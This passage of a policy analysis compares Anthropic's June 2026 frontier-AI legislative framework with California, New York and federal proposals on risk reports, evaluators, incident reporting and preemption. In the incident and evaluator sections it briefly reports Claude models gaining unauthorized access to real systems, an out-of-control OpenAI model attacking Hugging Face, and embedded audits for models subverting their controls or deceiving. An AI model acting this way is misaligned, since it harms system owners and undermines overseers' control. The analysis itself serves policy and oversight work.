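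| System cards | Not requested | For new and substantially revised models | For new and substantially modified models | For models that are more capable, or have weaker safeguards, than earlier ones |
| Risk reports | None | None | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Public reports on all four risks every six months |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | None | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York; 24 hours in both if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days |
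| Whistleblowers | Direct employees only | Reliance on existing laws | California: employees who work on serious safety risks; New York: no provision | Employees and contractors |
| Outside evaluation | None proposed | None | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | At least one independent evaluator, engaged regularly |
| Security | No separate duty | No separate duty | Describe how the company protects unreleased model weights | Security program, break-in tests and reports to the government |

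### Which companies the duties would cover

A company that earns $200 million a year from AI and spends $300 million a year on AI research would have no duties under the June 2026 proposal, however capable its models were, because it meets neither of the proposal's financial tests. A law using the $100 million revenue figure that Anthropic suggested in 2025 would have covered the company, provided its models also met the law's computing threshold.

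If this company had trained a model with, say, 2 × 10²⁶ operations, state law would still require it to publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, report serious incidents, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a safety framework. In New York, the attorney general could not fine it for breaching these duties, because the RAISE Act's civil penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

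Anthropic's new revenue figure matches California's. SB 53 had originally used $100 million, and legislators raised the figure in 2025 to answer the bill's opponents. But the two rules count different money. California counts all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, whereas Anthropic proposed counting only revenue from AI, with research spending as an alternative test. Two imaginary companies show the effect:

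- A retailer with $20 billion in sales earns $50 million from AI, spends $400 million on AI research and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. California treats it as a large developer, but the June 2026 duties would not apply.
- A start-up with no sales spends $1.5 billion on research and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It would fall under the June 2026 duties, but California's law does not reach it.

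The second case is probably more important for safety, since a company can build a dangerous model long before it has many customers.

The lower computing threshold would also become less effective over time. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei estimated that training algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2026 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2028. The rules would then no longer cover a company that trained only such models, even though its models were no safer. Anthropic suggested that an agency review the criteria every year and that legislators might later add a threshold based on capabilities. Until they did, the law would not cover a small company with a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Newsom had made the same objection to SB 1047.

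### Which risks developers would have to test for

The June 2026 duties focus on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. Anthropic chose these four risks because it considered their potential harm severe, hard to reverse, and plausible in the near term.

The most important addition in 2026 is cyberattacks, which the 2025 transparency framework did not mention. Under state law in both California and New York, a cyberattack counts toward catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital network in which a criminal directs the model step by step would not obviously meet that definition, although this is the kind of help that made Mythos Preview worrying. Testing for "offensive cyber operations" would cover such an attack.

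Anthropic also recommended defining catastrophic risk as SB 53 does, which creates a drafting problem. A legislature that copied both passages would have to make clear that the narrow definition does not limit the tests.

Automated research is new to Anthropic's legislative proposals and is absent from the state laws' definitions. Anthropic gave no measure of it in the framework, but its Responsible Scaling Policy sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, Anthropic thought it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

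The June 2026 proposal no longer lists chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks developers must test for. If a model gave expert help with a nerve agent, the state laws would require a large developer to consider the danger in its safety framework and summarize its assessment. The proposal would not require tests, a risk report or an outside review for that danger. Its borrowed definition of catastrophic risk still covers these weapons, so a developer would have to report a nerve-agent attack that killed 60 people if its model had materially contributed.

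Anthropic's other policies are broader on this point. According to the company's Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety practices, the Responsible Scaling Policy still covers chemical weapons, and the separate framework it uses to comply with state law covers radiological and nuclear threats too. Anthropic did not explain the omission in June, nor did it explain why it had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund guessed that the company had come to think such risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For chemical weapons, the framework's discussion of biology suggests a possible reason. Unlike a poison, a released virus copies itself and spreads from person to person. That may justify giving biology priority, but adding chemical tests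 to the same evaluations would probably take little extra work.

### What developers would publish

Anthropic asked for less detail in safety frameworks than California already requires. California's SB 53 lists ten subjects, including how a developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. Anthropic's minimum list has four: the models covered, the methods of evaluating and reducing each risk, the responsible executive, and the process for changing the framework.

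California also requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under Anthropic's minimum, the developer would only have to describe its process for making changes. A company that dropped a safeguard would have to justify doing so in California, but not necessarily under a federal law based on the June proposal. But Anthropic added a yearly certification of compliance to a government agency, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation.

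Anthropic's June 2026 proposal also narrowed the duty to publish system cards. California and New York require a report for every new frontier model. The proposal would require one only for a model that is materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than any the developer has released before, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A developer that released a cheaper version of its best model with the same safeguards would have nothing to publish until its next risk report. This saves paperwork with little loss of safety, as long as the developer judges correctly that the new model is no more dangerous. Outsiders could not easily check that judgment, because the developer would not yet have published the test results.

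Risk reports are a larger change. A system card might show that a model can help a biologist modify a virus. A risk report must also explain who might misuse that ability, which filters and security measures guard against this, and how much risk remains. It covers all the models the developer offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Anthropic's standard for openness is that a reader with only public information should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything.

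Under the closest equivalent in state law, large developers in California confidentially send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, whereas in New York the state has to agree to one. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, but legislators removed that requirement. Anthropic's proposal would make much of this information public, though only half as often.

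New York's law creates an office closer to the agency Anthropic had in mind. The office, part of the Department of Financial Services, will receive the reports and can add reporting requirements. A large developer has to file a statement identifying itself and its main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. But the fines are small. Both states cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, and New York allows up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million a year. This is a good argument for penalties that grow with revenue, as Anthropic proposed.

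### Incidents, whistleblowers and security

Since July 2024, Anthropic has wanted a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. California adopted that deadline, but New York chose 72 hours, which Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at Wiley, describe as a marked departure from California's law.

The June 2026 proposal is more lenient in an emergency than California and New York law. Both states require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the proposal has no such rule. Anthropic's 2024 argument that a short deadline distracts the people handling an incident is weak in these cases, because both states let a developer amend its report later and a first notice could be a few sentences long.

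Anthropic widened the definition of an incident. Under the state laws, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, but Anthropic would have developers report any theft. This is sensible because a government would want to know that criminals had a dangerous model before they used it.

The definition still omits some incidents in which models act on their own. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception counts only if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. If nobody was hurt and the models had not deceived the company, its proposal from seven weeks earlier would not have required a report. Reports of such incidents could help a government prepare for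 worse ones.

Anthropic reversed its earlier position on whistleblower protection. In 2024 it wanted SB 1047 to protect only developers' direct employees. When it restated its transparency proposal in December 2025, it added that companies should not punish employees who raise concerns about violations. In June 2026 it extended the proposed protection to contractors.

Anthropic's new whistleblower proposal goes well beyond SB 53, whose new protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. For example, a staffing agency might send someone to an AI company to test whether a model will help make a virus. If she found that managers were hiding the results, Anthropic's proposal would protect her, but SB 53's whistleblower rules would not, because legislators took contractors out of the bill. The framework does not discuss the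 company's earlier worry that such rules would extend to food vendors.

The security duties are mostly new as well. California and New York require developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights. Anthropic would require them to maintain a security program covering the whole development process, including the computers that train and run models and the risk from their own staff. Employees or hired testers would have to try to break in, and developers would tell the agency what kinds of weakness the tests found and how far the repairs had progressed. There would also be channels for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

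Anthropic said only that the protection should match the consequences of a theft. The Responsible Scaling Policy is more specific. For models that could greatly help with new biological weapons or automate research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at Level 4 on a scale developed by the research organization RAND. Williams and Freund explain that this level would protect against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic did not promise to reach it alone, and in June it did not propose that the law require it of everyone.

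### The rules for independent evaluators

Each developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, and regularly after that. Anthropic correctly presented this requirement and the risk reports as the points on which its framework goes further than the laws of California and New York. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Illinois's law, which Anthropic also supported, includes annual audits.

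The evaluator would see the latest risk report and system cards without redactions. It would also get access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions about them, their safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe. It would then publish a review of the risk report, covering four matters:

- whether the report contains enough information;
- whether its reasoning is rigorous;
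- whether the developer had good reasons for its redactions, and whether they hide anything important;
- whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claim, especially about the level of each risk.

Evaluators could not disclose trade secrets or national security information, but could publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. If evaluators lacked this right, a developer could delay its answers until the review was nearly due and then present the result as a full examination.

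Anthropic also discussed "evaluator shopping", in which developers seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators would have to certify their independence and might have to disclose their funding, shareholdings and board seats. Other possibilities were a waiting period before an evaluator's staff could work for a developer, and a shared industry fund to pay for reviews.

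Random assignment would be the strongest of these remedies. A rating might embarrass a developer that chose a lenient evaluator, but it would not prevent that choice. The industry fund would also help, because an evaluator that depends on one developer's fees has a reason to keep that developer happy. But the framework presents both as options for governments, and its basic requirement would still let a developer choose its own evaluator.

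These proposals also soften one of Anthropic's objections to SB 1047. In August 2024, it feared that state rules for auditors would indirectly bring back detailed safety standards. In 2026, it wanted governments to publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing those evaluators. The two positions are partly compatible because evaluators under the new plan judge how much risk remains, rather than whether a developer has followed detailed state rules.

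### What Anthropic took from its own policy

The evaluator rules and risk reports come largely from version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In that version, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that posed significant additional risks. It also listed what outside reviewers should address, including the adequacy of the report's information, its analytical rigor, the redactions and any disagreement with key claims. All of these reappear in the June framework. The sentence on confidentiality is nearly identical in both documents, including the examples of model architecture, cost and size.

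The one large difference is in outside review, where the legislative proposal is stricter than the company's promise. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review only if a report covers a model that passes the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has redacted information important for judging the risk. Williams and Freund criticized these conditions as too narrow and argued that when they are not met, the company would be "grading its own homework". The June framework would require regular outside reviews of every large frontier developer, including Anthropic, regardless of these conditions.

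Other parts of the policy are stricter than the proposal:

- Anthropic promises to publish an assessment within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significant additional risks. The June framework has no equivalent, so another developer could wait for its next six-monthly report.
- Reviewers and their superiors may not have family or romantic relationships with Anthropic's staff, or live with them. The June framework rules out "major conflicts of interest" without defining them.
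- Anthropic asks for the review within 30 days of giving the reviewer the report. The proposed law sets no deadline.
- The company's reports explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The law would require only an assessment of the risks.

Any of these would be easy to add to a bill, and the 30-day rule for internal models would narrow one of the proposal's more serious gaps.

Version 3.0 also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the industry should do. Earlier versions had implied that the company would stop developing or releasing a model if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this implied commitment in February, arguing that a careful developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. Its recommendations for the industry remained ambitious. It said that at each level of danger, a developer should make "a strong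 argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and that third parties should ideally decide whether the argument is good enough.

The June framework does not require developers to make such a case. If the evidence were too weak to support a conclusion either way, a developer would fail the test in the February recommendations but might face no consequence under the June proposal.

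The timing also followed an existing plan. In the May version of its roadmap, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 July 2026 to publish ambitious proposals for policymakers, and the framework appeared three weeks early. The roadmap proposed a "regulatory ladder", with requirements that grow as models become more dangerous. Anthropic thought existing models needed transparency and basic oversight, but expected more rigorous outside testing, stronger incident reporting and deeper government oversight to become necessary. For the most advanced systems, it thought regulation might come to resemble that of nuclear energy or finance. The framework fulfills the promise on outside testing better than the one on incident reporting, where it broadens the definition of an incident but keeps the same reporting deadline.

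### Evaluators at work in 2026

Anthropic had tried this kind of review before proposing it. On 8 May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could automate research. METR later updated the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and each version has an appendix on how METR did the work. This shows that a published review can lead a developer to correct its report. The process can also be slow. The review came out more than two months after the end of February, and at that pace the public would have an unreviewed report for over a third of each six-month cycle.

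In the autumn Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said the company wanted outsiders to understand its systems almost as well as it did. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies.

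METR decides what to publish. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. According to a Ukrainian report that quotes the terms, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These rights closely resemble those in the June framework, but METR has greater access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and had begun talks with others.

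The company compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. SE Gyges (2026) had already rejected that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September, when Amodei first promised the access. He argued that METR was too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research center that also hosted some of those employees.

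Gyges is right about authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is in Anthropic's offices only because Anthropic allows it. A law based on the June framework would partly fix this by requiring developers to engage an evaluator and letting an agency intervene if the evaluator lacked time or access. The objection about social ties is harder to resolve. Few people can test frontier models well, and many of them know each other. Strict rules like those for accountants could exclude many of these people, at least until governments had trained or funded more.

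OpenAI announced a more limited program in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it reached agreements with four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Two of the projects have these terms:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the group also won the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work.
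- Transluce will spend six weeks on-site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he too concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge.

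These arrangements reach further into a company than the June framework would. Apollo Research had argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Its reasons were that a model can cause harm during internal use, long before its developer finishes it, and that the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Apollo's example was an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by an out-of-control OpenAI model. It maintained that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Under the June framework, an evaluator could ask about safeguards and test the most capable models, but would have no right to watch them in training or search the company's records.

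The OpenAI projects cover fewer risks than the proposed reviews would. Apollo and Transluce are studying how models behave when they might deceive or evade people, which mainly concerns loss of control. A full review would also have to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. Anthropic's group of evaluators has a wider range because it includes SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks.

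By December 2026, qualified evaluators existed but were scarce, and METR was working with both companies. If a law required reviews of every large developer twice a year, the same few organizations would have to do most of them, and random assignment would make little difference with only two or three candidates for each subject. Public money for new evaluators, which Anthropic also recommended, may therefore matter as much as requiring developers to hire them.

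### Preparing for biological and cyber attacks

The second part of the framework covers what governments should do to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. These measures would help even against an attacker who used a model from a company that ignored the rules, or no AI at all. Anthropic presented them as priorities for experts to develop and did not say what they would cost.

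Against biological attacks, it proposed measures at three stages:

1. **Prevention.** Companies that make DNA to order, and those that sell machines for making it, would have to screen requests for dangerous sequences and verify customers who order them. Laboratory safety rules would extend to privately funded research, and anyone working with the most dangerous pathogens would undergo vetting.
2. **Detection.** Governments would build monitoring systems that can notice an unfamiliar pathogen as well as a known one. They would also maintain laboratories and teams able to trace an attack to its source.
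3. **Response.** Governments would stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers, make hospitals and transit hubs more resistant to airborne disease, and invest in antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. They would prepare factories and clinical trial plans in advance, so that vaccine makers could start quickly.

The cyber measures reflect what Anthropic learned from Project Glasswing, where finding flaws proved much easier than fixing them. Anthropic recommended funding the national cybersecurity agency and similar bodies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports as they did then, each in under seven days. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to install patches on a schedule suited to their sector. Governments would pay to maintain important open-source software and send engineers to water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals that could not defend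 themselves.

A strategic reserve would hold spare control equipment for power grids and water systems, because replacements can be slow to arrive after a destructive attack. AI developers would get legal protection for sharing information about threats and jailbreaks with each other and the government.

Little of this had appeared in Anthropic's earlier legislative proposals, since the 2024 letters and the 2025 transparency framework dealt only with developers. The June framework extends two recommendations from the company's March 2025 submission to the White House, which called for sharing threat intelligence with AI companies and having government agencies test models for national security risks. The closest precedent on biology is Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which supported compulsory screening of DNA orders and investment in early detection, air purification,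 protective equipment and faster vaccines. The reserve of grid equipment and the binding patch schedules appear in none of these documents.

In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had also promised to make recommendations on early detection and response once a model could significantly help experts create biological weapons capable of more harm than any past catastrophe. The June proposals cover the same subject more generally. They do not identify the routes to a weapon that most worried Anthropic. The company had promised to share those with policymakers and would have good reason not to publish them.

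Anthropic had no comparable list for loss of control and automated research. It mentioned the ability to detect AI systems acting outside their developers' control and the infrastructure to contain or shut them down, but called this agenda less mature and promised to publish more as its research progressed. The framework relies almost entirely on developers' duties for those two risks.

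## State laws and federal preemption

Anthropic wrote the Advanced AI Framework mainly for Congress, but all the frontier model laws the company had helped pass by June 2026 were state laws. It has said since 2024 that it would prefer federal rules, but it backed state laws because it doubted that Congress would act in time. In June it kept this preference but asked Congress for much more before federal law could replace state laws.

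### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025, House Republicans added a provision to President Trump's budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times that June. *In 10 years, all bets are off*, a news report on his essay, quotes him as "sympathetic" to the ban's aims of sparing companies from inconsistent state laws and protecting America's position against China. He objected to the ban's length because he thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. He also thought that a ban without a federal plan would leave neither the states nor Congress able to respond.

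In 2025, Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard that could have superseded state laws once Congress adopted it. He was therefore willing to give up state laws on frontier models in exchange for a federal law that required only disclosure.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. In October, when administration allies accused Anthropic of working against the president's AI policy, Amodei replied that many other AI companies had opposed the moratorium too. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that the company still supported a unified federal approach.

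### Which state bills Anthropic supported and opposed

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, two months after the moratorium failed. It wrote that frontier AI safety was "best addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI would keep advancing even without agreement in Washington. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic as a supporter in its analysis of the bill, alongside labor, civil society and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

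SB 53 itself preempts regulation of frontier models by California's cities and counties. By endorsing the bill, Anthropic had already accepted a small version of the trade it would later discuss with Congress, in which lower levels of government give up regulatory powers in return for a uniform law.

Anthropic also supported New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. According to Terms.Law (2026), a legal website, Anthropic wanted each state to go further than the last, while OpenAI wanted states to copy one another until they had created a national standard without Congress. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called this "reverse federalism". OpenAI therefore pressed Governor Hochul to match New York's bill to California's law. Both companies backed the Illinois audit law but disagreed over a bill in Massachusetts. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI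 Safety Bill*, Anthropic praised the state senate's version for raising safety standards, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested a requirement closer to an Illinois bill.

Besides the original version of SB 1047, the clearest case of Anthropic opposing a state bill is Illinois's SB 3444, which would have shielded AI companies from liability. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing rival bills in the state (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Gizmodo. Anthropic was also working behind the scenes to change or kill the bill. Its opposition fits its 2024 letters, which relied on liability as the main incentive for developers to be careful.

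On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a bipartisan political group that supports AI safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger protections. A rival group, Leading the Future, wanted a single national framework in place of state laws. It had raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

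### The federal moves against state laws

After the moratorium failed, its supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, said at the time that this would be difficult. By its count, a preemption bill going through the normal process needed the votes of seven Democratic senators, who would want some substantive federal AI policy in return.

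Trump's executive order of December 2025 avoided that problem by telling federal agencies to challenge state laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Anthropic kept preparing to comply with California's SB 53. Eight days after the order, it published its compliance plan and again asked for a national law. According to Wu (2025), in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, the plan was the first from a major technology company.

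By June 2026 Trump was urging Congress to replace the state rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Congress was negotiating a deal to combine preemption of state AI laws with new online safety legislation. Anthropic published its own terms on 10 June.

### What the June 2026 clause would allow

The preemption clause takes up one paragraph of the Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic set four conditions in it:

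1. **A minimum for the federal law.** Congress should leave state laws in place until it has passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, one that at least equals the "strongest measures" in the framework. In the meantime, states keep full authority to legislate.
2. **A limited subject.** Even a strong federal law should displace state law only on the functions that Congress expressly takes over. Anthropic's examples are testing for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting.
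3. **Doubts resolved for the states.** Courts should read any preemption narrowly and keep state authority where the text is ambiguous.
4. **No shield from lawsuits.** A developer that complies with the federal law should not gain immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption that it is not liable under state law.

The third condition concerns implied preemption. Congress can override state law explicitly, but courts can also infer that it meant to, either because federal rules on a subject are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones or because a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Anthropic asked Congress to rule out all implied preemption of state law, including any based on the claim that federal law occupies the whole field of AI.

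Suppose Congress passes a law whose only requirement is that large developers publish safety frameworks and system cards, and the law overrides all state laws on AI. One of those is a child-safety law that requires chatbot companies to check users' ages and stop their products from encouraging minors to harm themselves.

Anthropic's clause would rule out this override entirely. A disclosure law doesn't require independent evaluation, impose security duties or provide any power to block a release, so it falls below the minimum. California, New York and Illinois would keep their frontier-model laws, and the child-safety law would also stand.

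If Congress adopted everything in the framework, federal law could replace Illinois's audits and most of the reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The child-safety law would survive, because protecting children from chatbots is not among the functions Congress would have taken over. If a chatbot harmed a child and the parents sued under state law, the company could tell the court it had followed every federal rule, but the court would not have to presume that the company had therefore been careful enough.

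A law closer to the boundary, such as one requiring developers of frontier models to test how their models respond to distressed teenagers and publish the results, would be harder to classify. A developer could argue that Congress had taken over the testing of frontier models. But the state would probably win under the third condition, because the federal tests concern catastrophes and a court would resolve any doubt in the state's favor.

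The clause would therefore protect state laws on subjects such as child safety and consumer protection whatever Congress did, but it would protect state laws on catastrophic risk only until Congress passed a strong enough law. After that, a state could no longer require stricter audits if Congress had taken over auditing.

### What is new in it

Anthropic already preferred a federal standard and treated state laws as a fallback, but the minimum it set for preemption in June 2026 was new, or at least much higher than before. In October 2026 Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the company had said "since 2024" that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. Amodei's 2025 essay does not fit that account well, because under its proposal a federal transparency standard would have been enough to supersede state laws. By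 June 2026, the same standard would not have justified any preemption.

The rules on interpretation and liability are also new as a legislative proposal, although they follow from Anthropic's emphasis on liability in 2024. In January 2026, The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* made a similar case for keeping ordinary state claims alongside federal standards, arguing that such claims provide remedies for harm without imposing conflicting technical requirements. This is mostly right, but a large verdict can influence a company's designs almost as much as a regulation can, and juries in two states may disagree about what was reasonable.

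Congress would have to draft the liability rule carefully. Under the federal law on car safety, compliance does not exempt a manufacturer from liability under state common law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court nevertheless threw out a claim over a missing airbag because the claim conflicted with a federal policy of letting manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. Anthropic's proposed ban on implied preemption would help prevent such a result, but only if Congress included it with the liability rule.

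A more serious weakness is that the minimum is ambiguous. Anthropic wrote that a federal law must match the "strongest measures" in the framework, but it presented the strongest one, the power to block or restrict a model, as a set of options. A strict reading would require Congress to grant the most forceful of these powers before preempting any state law, while a looser one might require only the recommended duties and a lighter deterrent, such as fines. Anthropic's summary asks for a law "at least as strong as the framework", which does not settle the question. No one could rule on it either, because the clause is a lobbying position and Congress can preempt state law on whatever terms it likes.

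### The case for a single national law

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of preemption argue that many differing state rules will slow innovation. A company that sells one model everywhere cannot easily build a different one for each state, so it has to follow the strictest rule or stay out of some markets. Critics of Amodei's 2025 essay thought this applied even to disclosure rules. Mittelsteadt argued in Reason that fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome and might make models harder for the public to understand. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, added that the leading state bills went well beyond transparency, with audits, algorithmic assessments and in some cases criminal penalties.

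Outside evaluation strengthens this argument because qualified evaluators are scarce, and each additional state with its own audit rules would take up more of their time. If ten states each required a separate review of every large developer, evaluators might spend most of their time fitting the same findings to ten sets of rules instead of examining models more closely.

The other main argument is that catastrophic risk is a matter of national security. The federal government has classified intelligence about biological weapons, laboratories that can test for them and the power to negotiate with other countries. A state official may be unable to judge a developer's report on virus design without information that only federal agencies have. An opinion piece published by Fox News proposed dividing the work as it is for cars, with the federal government setting safety standards for the gravest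 dangers and states dealing with everyday ones. Anthropic's clause would lead to roughly this division once Congress had passed a strong law.

State AI bills also face a constitutional objection, which Andreessen Horowitz has raised, according to AINews. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden that commerce too heavily. But such challenges are difficult to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California set standards for pork sold in the state even though farmers elsewhere raised nearly all of the pigs.

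The existing state laws on frontier models appear to impose modest costs. The three states' laws are similar, and their heavier duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford compliance staff. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed and that those enacted largely mirrored what companies already did. California's law also includes a way to avoid duplication without preemption. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate federal rules that meet certain conditions, and a developer could then satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal one.

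The entrepreneur Gabriel Weinberg goes further in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, arguing that variety is useful because independent legislatures will try ideas that a single regulator would miss. He would have Congress set a minimum on matters such as national security and let states exceed it. The history of outside audits gives him some support. California removed them from SB 53, but Illinois adopted them the following year, when Congress had still passed nothing.

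The national security argument is the strongest of these, but it supports federal testing and federal control over releases more than it supports preemption. It gives little reason to remove state laws before a federal system exists, which is the situation the first part of Anthropic's clause addresses.

### The federal bills

Six days before Anthropic published its clause, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) names Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as its lead authors. The 269-page draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according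 to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

The draft went beyond disclosure by including audits of the leading developers twice a year. But unions, consumer groups and other House Democrats opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought it was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but his *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) concluded that its preemption was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

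The House draft would not have met Anthropic's second condition, because its ban on state laws about the development of AI models could have covered laws unrelated to catastrophes, such as one on the use of copyrighted books in training. Anthropic did not name the draft on 10 June, but it asked for blocking power "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress", which implies that it considered the draft too weak.

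Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. By September, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating another bill. Their plan, as described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would give developers a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the extent was unclear because the senators had not published a text.

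Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

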